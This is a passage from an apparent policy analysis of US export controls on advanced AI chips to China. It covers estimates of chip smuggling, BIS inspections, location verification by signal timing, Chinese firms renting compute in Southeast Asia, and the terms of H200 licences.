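Epoch AI's figure is higher for 2025 partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells. This assumption has some support, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and the Supermicro indictment also mentions B200s. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s than CNAS did.

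The last three sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method for counting dealer sales and most of the numbers in it from the same CNAS work. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases and the Malaysian customs gap are better checks on the CNAS figure. If the whole gap was smuggling, its roughly 100,000 chips would be about a fifth of Epoch AI's total. That share is plausible for one route among several, but the gap would also be consistent with a total half as large.

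### An illustration: how many chips might the new licences stop?

These estimates can give a rough idea of what better visibility might achieve. The example below covers only the new licence requirement for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured three of its four inputs.

Chips stopped per year = N × s × d × (1 − r)

- N is the number of chips that smugglers would bring into China in a year without the new licences. The example uses 280,000, Epoch AI's median for 2025.
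- s is the share of those chips that would pass through the five countries, here 70 per cent. In Epoch AI's list of cases the share is about 95 per cent, but investigators have concentrated on Southeast Asia and may have missed other routes.
- d is the share of the chips on that route that officials or suppliers detect and stop in time, here 30 per cent.
- r is the share of the stopped chips that smugglers replace by buying through other countries, here 50 per cent.

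With these values, 196,000 chips would pass through the five countries. Officials and suppliers would stop 58,800 of them, and smugglers would replace half of those, so the licences would reduce smuggling by 29,400 chips a year, or about 10 per cent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Less favourable value | Chips stopped | More favourable value | Chips stopped |
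|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share through the five countries | 50% | 21,000 | 90% | 37,800 |
| Detected and stopped in time | 10% | 9,800 | 50% | 49,000 |
| Replaced through other countries | 90% | 5,880 | 10% | 52,920 |

Rerouting affects the result most, changing it ninefold between the two rerouting values, compared with fivefold for detection and less than twofold for the share of chips passing through the five countries. These ratios depend on the ranges used, and the rerouting range is wide because there is so little evidence about rerouting. But easy rerouting would undermine even excellent enforcement. If officials stopped every smuggled chip in the five countries and smugglers replaced 90 per cent of them elsewhere, the reduction would be only 19,600 chips, fewer than in the original example.

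The number of chips stopped also depends heavily on the total number smuggled, N. Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 110,000 to 751,000 chips, and the licences would stop about 11,600 at the low end and 78,900 at the high end. The percentage stopped would be the same in both cases, so N can't be used to judge how well the licences work. The example also leaves out deterrence, though some smugglers may give up once every order needs a licence.

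Limited evidence suggests that licence requirements can fail to stop diversion. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Vietnam since November 2023, yet All Eyes on Wagner traced small shipments of A100s from a Vietnamese company to China in July and October 2024. The small amounts could mean that the requirement kept most smugglers away from Vietnam, or that they had no reason to use it while Malaysia required no licence.

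Detection also has to come early to count in this calculation. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer, who had legally received it as a sample in late 2025 and later received several smaller deliveries. Gigabyte identified the buyer about a year after the sale, too late to keep the rack out of China. If it had learned of the move within weeks, it could have cancelled the later deliveries.

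Since the November rule took effect, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. While the pause lasts, smugglers will have to find chips already in those countries or order new ones through other countries. If they reroute orders, customs statistics could show a sudden rise in server imports to a country with few data centres.

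Statistical estimates of smuggling are probably too imprecise to show whether the rule had worked. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 ranges from 110,000 to 751,000 chips, so even a 50 per cent fall could easily go undetected. BIS would need to check enough of the chips themselves after their sale to know how many had gone missing.

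## Checks after the sale: inspections, host-country reporting and location verification

American officials can look for missing chips by visiting the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security has done this for years, but it has made too few visits to keep track of AI chips that way alone. The buyer's government can also require companies to report the chips they hold or ship, and a computer elsewhere can estimate a chip's location by timing a signal to it.

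### Inspections

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS specialists review shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. An export control officer then visits the customer to see whether the goods are there and the customer is using them as intended. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the customer refused entry or the officer could not find the company. Staff should put a company on a watch list after an unfavourable or unverified rating, and an unfavourable one should also lead to an investigation.

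The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. These figures cover everything BIS controls, so only some of the checks can have involved AI chips.

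In China and Hong Kong, BIS selected 174 shipments for a visit in fiscal 2024, about one in every 10,000 American exports there. BIS tries to pick the risky shipments out of a mass of ordinary goods, so the low ratio is less worrying than how the checks were handled. The auditors reviewed 642 checks from five years and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had failed to put companies with bad results on its watch list. Its tracking software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has started to act on them.

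BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. For 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million, more than twice the $191 million BIS had in 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* reports that the request includes 40 more export control officers abroad, though they would achieve little if their findings went unread for a year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this budget would give BIS enough resources.

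A visit can establish that particular machines are in a building on a given day, but only if the officer knows which machines to look for, and BIS often lacks that information. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its records show what suppliers have shipped over time, not what a data centre should hold now, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

An officer with a list of serial numbers would not have to check every server. If a tenth of the servers at a large site are missing or fake, a random sample of 30 from the list will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). If only one in a hundred is missing or fake, a sample of that size will include none of them about three times in four. Inspections are therefore much better at catching large-scale diversion, like that alleged in the Supermicro case, than an operator who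 sells a few machines out of a working data centre.

The calculation assumes that the officer can recognise a fake. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while an inspector looked at replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and examining labels for tampering. They consider switching a chip on and verifying its identity cryptographically to be stronger proof than a serial number, which a smuggler can forge.

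A supplier can stop selling to a customer solely because inspections were blocked, without proving where the chips went. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the company's no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, The Korea Times reported.

Some checks are cheaper than sending an officer. Staff at a data centre can carry a camera around while an inspector tells them which racks to open, though AI-generated video has made this less trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, so removing a few more would not be a great burden. But BIS would need a register of serial numbers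 and owners, which it doesn't have, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could tell a real chip from a replica.

### What Malaysia and Singapore require

A host government can require local companies to hand over records that BIS has no power to collect. Malaysia's trade ministry began using that power in July 2025, when it required a permit for any powerful AI chip of US origin to be exported, transhipped or moved through the country. It relied on the Strategic Trade Act's catch-all section, which covers goods not on the official control list, and told companies to give at least 30 days' notice.

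The permit gives Malaysian officials a record of chips that leave openly. It doesn't cover a sale from one Malaysian company to another, and it relies on an honest declaration. Customs officers found the 30 misdeclared servers at Kuala Lumpur airport only by inspecting the shipment.

Electricity records could also expose false claims about how many servers a company is running. Since 95 eight-chip H100 servers draw about one megawatt, a company that claims to be running 10,000 of them should be using roughly 105 megawatts. If it uses a tenth of that, most of the servers are either switched off or somewhere else. A government that required data centres to disclose both their power use and their chip purchases could make this comparison for every large site without visiting any of them. The comparison would miss some cases, because older machines could be using the electricity, and a meter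 reading doesn't show who is using the chips.

Singapore has taken a more limited view of its duties. Its government told parliament in February 2025 that it enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral ones, such as the US limits on AI chips. It also said that it expects companies to consider the foreign rules that apply to them and does not condone using Singapore to evade those rules. So a company that openly re-exports a server without an American licence may not be breaking Singaporean law, but one that lies to its supplier may be committing fraud, as prosecutors allege in the Aperia case.

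The US government is seeking more cooperation from its partners. BIS says in its Annual Report to Congress that recent trade agreements with several countries require them to align their export controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement. Such an agreement could help BIS a great deal if it led a government to require serial numbers in customs declarations and share them. A general promise to cooperate would add less, particularly in a country whose officers already join BIS on inspections, as Singapore's did at Megaspeed.

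### How a reply time limits a chip's location

Inspectors and customs officers cannot watch a chip continuously. Location verification comes closer by timing the chip's response to a message from a landmark, a server in a known location.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the signal can have covered at most 200t km in total. Half of that was the return journey, so:

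maximum distance in km = 100 × t

If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of that landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia. A 1-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is in Malaysia, because all the land within 100 km of that city is Malaysian.

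A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds to reach Singapore, the chip may be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. But a reply from a chip just across the strait in Johor could take as long if the network was busy or routed the message indirectly. A regulator that treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would therefore accuse many innocent data-centre operators. It makes more sense to require owners to prove that a chip is close to where it should be.

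The landmark must also verify which chip is replying. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can sign a reply. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the key is very difficult to remove. Someone with physical access and specialised equipment might still be able to do so. The method also works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips through a port or a warehouse.

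### How accurate the tests have been

Researchers have tested the timing method on rented AI chips and on ordinary internet computers. The figures below for rented chips come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). Those for ordinary computers come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal that cites studies by Kohls and Diaz and by Sheng and colleagues.

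| What the researchers located | Landmarks used | Accuracy | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| A rented Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| A rented machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of one landmark | 9 of 11 |
| Ordinary computers in Europe | 80 | About 100 km | Not given |
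| Ordinary computers in the United States | 450 | About 100 km | Not given |

In the B200 test, the fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula put the chip within 79 km of the landmark that sent it. The other readings narrowed the area further. Alpay and Alpay started with 169 landmarks but discarded one whose registered position was evidently wrong, since its reply time was physically impossible. In the Sofia test, even the most informative reply time placed the machine only within 3,168 km of a landmark, so the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay explain that such messages can get low priority or take indirect routes, which makes the calculated limit much larger than the true distance.

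An error of 100 or even 270 km would not matter for most smuggling routes, because Malaysia and Singapore are so far from China. It would matter in northern Vietnam, which borders China, and in Taiwan, where the strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The unsigned proposal recommends placing extra landmarks near such borders. Nobody in these tests tried to deceive the researchers. Alpay and Alpay describe their method as suitable for cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof.

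Some researchers want to replace the secret key with a physical fingerprint, since tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made the processing units inside each of 24 rented H200s compete to update a shared counter, and recorded the order in which they finished. They ran the test 480 times. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

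That is a good result for 24 chips, but the test takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a method that relies on timing to the millisecond. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be consistent, and say that somebody must check whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up and travel. For now the fingerprint looks more useful for recognising a chip during an inspection than for locating it.

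### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had location software, which customers could choose whether to install, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries the Reuters account. The software would time communication with Nvidia's servers. A company official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better features for verifying their identity, and was considering it for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

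The product, Fleet Intelligence, also reports power use, temperature and faults, so honest data centre operators have their own reasons to install it. It also checks cryptographically whether a chip is running approved software, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Nvidia published the code that customers install and said that the program only monitors chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not use the program to switch off a chip it located in China.

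Smugglers will not opt in to an optional check. Nvidia partly addressed this in November 2026 by deciding to make the software compulsory for AI cloud companies abroad, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The software also covers only about 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would provide only about 1 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply the world had at the end of 2025.

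The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal duty rather than the company's choice. The bill calls for verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, which would allow the delay method but not require it. As introduced, it gave companies 180 days to comply. People familiar with the negotiations over the defence bill told Eastland that the text had changed very little. CNAS proposed that BIS make periodic proof that a chip is outside China a condition of the export licence, which would not need a new law.

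Under either arrangement, a chip that stops responding would be a reason to investigate, and BIS would need staff to do so. A million exported chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. If 1 per cent of those servers were offline at any moment, because they were being repaired or had not yet been unpacked, BIS would have 1,250 to follow up. It made 1,786 post-shipment visits in the whole of fiscal 2025, for every kind of product. Most cases would presumably have a routine explanation that BIS could confirm by video call, but the calls would still take staff time.

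### Objections to tracking chips

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Transformer reported that a demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google. A new network may therefore be unnecessary.

The chip industry's complaint that the technology is unproven has more substance. Trade associations want it validated on a global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this demand a catch-22 and points out that Nvidia described location software as "technically feasible to develop". Critics of the 180-day deadline say that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Petrie answers that the hardware already contains the necessary key. That holds for newer chips, but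 the tests so far involved a handful of machines, and a false alarm could cut off a legitimate company's supply. It would be reasonable to start with new Blackwell chips in a few countries and to require repeated failures before anyone acted.

Supporters respond to privacy concerns by saying that the method usually reveals only the country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a device could deliberately make its location reading less precise, leaving just enough detail to confirm that it is in the permitted region. A landmark very close to the chip could still locate it precisely.

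A data centre's location is rarely secret, though. Customers have more reason to worry about the other information Fleet Intelligence collects, such as how heavily the chips are used, and a legal requirement could exclude all of that.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against building kill switches or backdoors into chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s that would have given the government a way into encrypted phone calls. His argument is much weaker against the delay method, which times a chip's reply and needs neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data. But his concern has some basis, because some supporters of the method do want to go further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification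 for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method, raised the possibility that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places.

China made a similar complaint. TechInformed reported that in July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing has an interest in discouraging a technology that would expose smuggled chips, but its complaint can still affect legal sales, and buyers in other countries may share the suspicion. Transformer describes the fear that these buyers would turn to Huawei. Huawei's chips are far behind in quality and supply, so few buyers could switch without giving up a lot. That could change if Chinese chips improve, or if Washington starts using location data for purposes other than catching smugglers.

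None of these checks identifies who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor, location verification will place the chips in Johor, an inspector will find them in their racks, and the electricity meter will show that they are running. To learn who the customer is, BIS needs the data centre's rental records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer, but they rate this only moderately effective, and no export control authority does it yet.

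## Renting computing power outside China

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad often deals with two companies, one that owns the building and one that owns the servers. About 84 per cent of Southeast Asia's data centres are shared buildings whose tenants bring their own machines, according to figures from the investment firm Natixis in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. A Chinese company can't bring its own advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence, so a cloud company buys the chips, installs them in the building and rents them to the developer.

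ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was considering such an arrangement with Aolani Cloud of Singapore. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that Aolani would borrow from banks to buy Nvidia chips and supply ByteDance with computing power. ByteDance would sign a service contract and would not own the chips.

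Knowing who operates a data centre may reveal little about who uses its computers. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Asia Times reports that it began in 2022 as the overseas arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes this customer to be ByteDance, which seems a safe guess.

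Cloud companies want customers who will stay. Natixis cites a cost model in which the owner of a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must rent it out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. A single customer on a long contract keeps the cluster rented, but if that customer has to leave, the owner will struggle to cover those costs.

### Which work can move abroad

The developer's engineers can stay in China. They copy the training data to the foreign site, run the job remotely and copy the finished model back. On a 10-gigabit-per-second line, 100 terabytes of text would take about 22 hours to send. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 13 minutes to copy back.

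US export rules don't stop Chinese developers from bringing the weights of models they train abroad back to China, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and removed it in November, according to Holland & Knight.

Renting computing power abroad works well for training models. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, and that training has steadily moved abroad since the US tightened its controls in April 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that the two companies seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models.

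When Chinese developers train models on rented chips abroad, the distance between the engineers and the chips hardly matters, because nearly all the urgent traffic during training passes between chips in the same building. A signal takes 32.7 milliseconds to travel from Shantou, in southern China, to Singapore and back, according to kdwalmsley's *"Experts" wrong again*. Distance would matter if a developer split one training run between China and Malaysia, because the two groups of chips would have to keep exchanging results. In April 2026, ChinaTalk cited signal delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large-scale training. A reader replied under the article that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle, which seems to have been right.

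The delay also would not bother a user who already waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer. But the user's questions would have to leave China, as would any private customer records used for training. A developer could sensibly do the early training abroad, mostly on public text, and keep the later work with Chinese users' data in China.

The developer also risks losing access. In early November, before BIS issued its rule, Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease that Lutnick had reportedly defended, according to ChinaTalk. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was already pressing its cloud partners abroad, who faced a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. That quota resembles the 50 per cent test that BIS now finds in its 2023 rule, and Nvidia may have had the test in mind, though this is conjecture. Meeting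 the quota would not keep a large partner below the newer threshold.

Downing also reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million. The jump could mean that customers who could no longer rent were turning to smugglers, but tighter enforcement against smuggling would also raise the price.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Several researchers have tried to measure the rented computing power, mostly from news reports, tender documents and the size of data centres.

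ChinaTalk's April estimate began with clusters that cloud companies had built for particular Chinese customers. The largest was Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor. ChinaTalk gave each cluster a range of possible sizes, which was narrow where the chip count was confirmed and wide elsewhere. It then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a median total of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median was about 37 per cent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk thought Chinese companies could use in total.

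A second writer for ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork and said that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancelled out. It also supports only the total, not the rented share.

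*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower limits on the amount. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out left 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI companies use left about 11 million. A closer look at the smaller owners reduced this to 9 million available to rent, which is the upper limit. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported cases of Chinese companies renting. King thought the true figure was probably near the lower limit.

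In an October 2026 forecast, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, gave these figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. The Business Times puts these amounts at 23 and 32 per cent of China's total, with about two-thirds of the overseas demand in Southeast Asia.

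| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 37% | Simulation based on known clusters |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not given | Reported cases, and everything available to rent |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | About 1 million | 23% | Count of all sources of Chinese computing power |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% | Forecast made before the November rule |
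| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20% | New model of Chinese computing power |

The share fell from 37 to 20 per cent because ChinaTalk's total rose much more between April and November than its rented figure, which rose slightly. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, compared with 2.8 million in April and the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. The researchers roughly agree on how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but disagree on how much they have from other sources.

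Rentals also matter more to developers than their share of the total suggests, because training an advanced model takes a large cluster and rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals supply about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies could use for such training.

Much of this capacity is new. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the total was 1.2 million in November, it was about 500,000 at the start of the year. The April estimate of just over a million may therefore have been too high for its date, and King's figure of 670,000 may have been closer.

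All these figures would be much better if cloud companies disclosed how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American ones, and none would say. This lack of disclosure is also why King's upper limit is 13 times the lower one. Natixis, which studied data centres, could not identify every tenant. It linked 32 per cent of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants, but the figure would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

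Researchers also find mainly the most visible rentals. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Data centres that large are hard to hide, but a few hundred chips rented through an ordinary cloud account leave no outward sign. Reuters had to search Chinese procurement documents to discover that Shenzhen University was using A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud, as Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) recounts, and a private company would not have published such documents.

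BIS may soon know more than the researchers do, because the licence applications that data centres submit before the February deadline could give it a first official count, though only of the operators that apply.

### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

Some Chinese companies have preferred to own the chips they use abroad rather than rent them. Between May 2025 and May 2026, when sellers could doubt that the headquarters test still applied, Chinese subsidiaries in Southeast Asia may have bought advanced chips without licences. One source put the number in the hundreds of thousands. BIS can't check this against its files, because sellers who thought they didn't need a licence wouldn't have applied for one. Estimates of rented computing power may also include some of these chips, because an outsider who learns that a Johor site has a Chinese tenant can't easily tell who owns the servers.

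Nvidia said that the guidance of 31 May 2026 changed nothing, which is also BIS's view. Taken at face value, the statement also means that Nvidia had not been selling to these subsidiaries without licences. But server makers and distributors handle many of the final sales, and Nvidia's statement doesn't establish whether they sold without licences.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for permission to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure on 19 November that ChinaTalk describes. BIS returned all the applications without action, neither approving nor refusing them. The chips would have roughly matched everything that Chinese companies rent abroad. Inside China, H200 licences are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so the two companies sought more than seven times as many chips abroad as they could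 have bought together at home. Even without a sale, BIS learned from the applications how large the planned sites were and where they would be.

### Moonshot AI in Thailand

The US government has said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, used advanced American chips in Thailand. China's embassy said that this accusation, and another that the company copied from American models, were entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

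Even if the statement is true, it doesn't establish whether anyone broke the law. A sale to a Moonshot subsidiary would have needed a licence. Whether a rental from a Thai company needed one depends on BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule. An ordinary rental is at least plausible, because Natixis estimates that more than 45 per cent of Thailand's data-centre capacity is linked to China.

Some technical evidence suggests that Chinese developers have used chips they could not legally buy. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Such signs might show which type of chip was used, but not whether it was rented abroad, for example in Thailand, or smuggled into China.

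Washington began examining rentals more closely after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. BIS now says that a rule from nearly three years earlier covered some of these rentals.

### What the November rule leaves open

Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, told the Wall Street Journal that the new rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Before the rule, SemiAnalysis had expected large Chinese technology companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. How much of that capacity they will still lease depends on several remaining options, some of which nobody is known to be using.

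The most direct option is for suppliers and data centres to apply for licences. BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, and will decide them case by case, but it has not published what it will consider. The ByteDance and Alibaba applications show demand for licences, but also that BIS can leave an applicant without one. Bankers are already reconsidering the loans for Aolani's ByteDance project. Aolani says it is working to remain compliant, which could mean applying for a licence or finding another customer.

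Under the new data-centre control, a data centre can still rent Chinese companies up to 757 H100s without a licence. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers, which could help them stay below the limit. It is unclear whether any operator has started doing this. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies now rent would take nearly 1,600 rentals of the maximum size, each at a separate data centre.

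A developer could use a few hundred chips to run a finished model or train a small one. Engineers have become much better since 2023 at training large models across several sites, according to a RAND study that Chip Briefing summarises. But BIS would probably treat such sites as linked and add up their chips.

**Recommender systems.** The exemption for software that ranks products or videos could matter more, because ByteDance runs some of the world's most heavily used recommender systems and is probably the main customer at DayOne's Johor sites. No public filing shows ByteDance relying on the exemption, so this too is conjecture. The exemption covers only recommendations, but Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, warned that a broad interpretation could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Even under a narrow interpretation, ByteDance could move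 its recommender systems to Johor and use the chips they had occupied in China to train language models.

**Chips from other designers.** A foreign data centre might try to avoid the rule by installing Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. There is no sign yet of Chinese developers doing this on a large scale, and Huawei has few chips to spare. It planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, according to Hindustan Times. Using Huawei's chips may also fail to avoid US law. BIS's foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips, so it can cover a powerful chip even if no American company designed it. Less powerful chips may escape the rule, but a developer would gain little by going abroad to use them.

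Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Kazakhstan looks like the harder choice, because suppliers have needed a licence for it since 2023. Japan has no such requirement, but Natixis says deals there are already under review. It also says ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the new rule.

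The data-centre control applies in all three countries, so a move helps a Chinese company only if the supplier doesn't learn who the customer is. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese AI companies are exploring data centres in Europe and the United States through local entities without obvious ties to China. The insiders called this risky and said it would be hard to find clusters large enough to train new models. BIS wrote its ownership checks to expose such entities. According to National Law Review, BIS can also tell a particular supplier that a sale needs a licence, without first adding a whole country to the list.

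Chinese companies may not need to hide when they rent computing power in the United States, because the rule doesn't cover American data centres. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies have so far preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If the new rule pushes some of them to rent in Virginia instead of Johor, American investigators could demand the rental records from a local company without a foreign government's help.

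## Other sources of chips: licensed Nvidia sales and Chinese production

A Chinese developer that loses access to the chips it rents in Johor can try to replace them at home. It can buy Nvidia's H200 under an American licence, or use chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Both sources fell well short of demand in 2026. The Chinese government held up most of the licensed chips, and Huawei could not get enough memory to make as many chips as its customers wanted.

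### The terms of an H200 licence

These sales became possible in January 2026 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits, while Nvidia's B200 is far above the TPP limit. BIS reviews a sale case by case only if the chips go from the United States to a user in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, which may be why ByteDance and Alibaba got no decision when they asked for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia.

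Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for the United States. For each product, the total computing power sold to China since launch cannot exceed half of that sold to US customers. Nvidia has mostly moved on to newer chips, which leaves little room for growth in total US sales of the H200 or in the amount China is allowed to buy.

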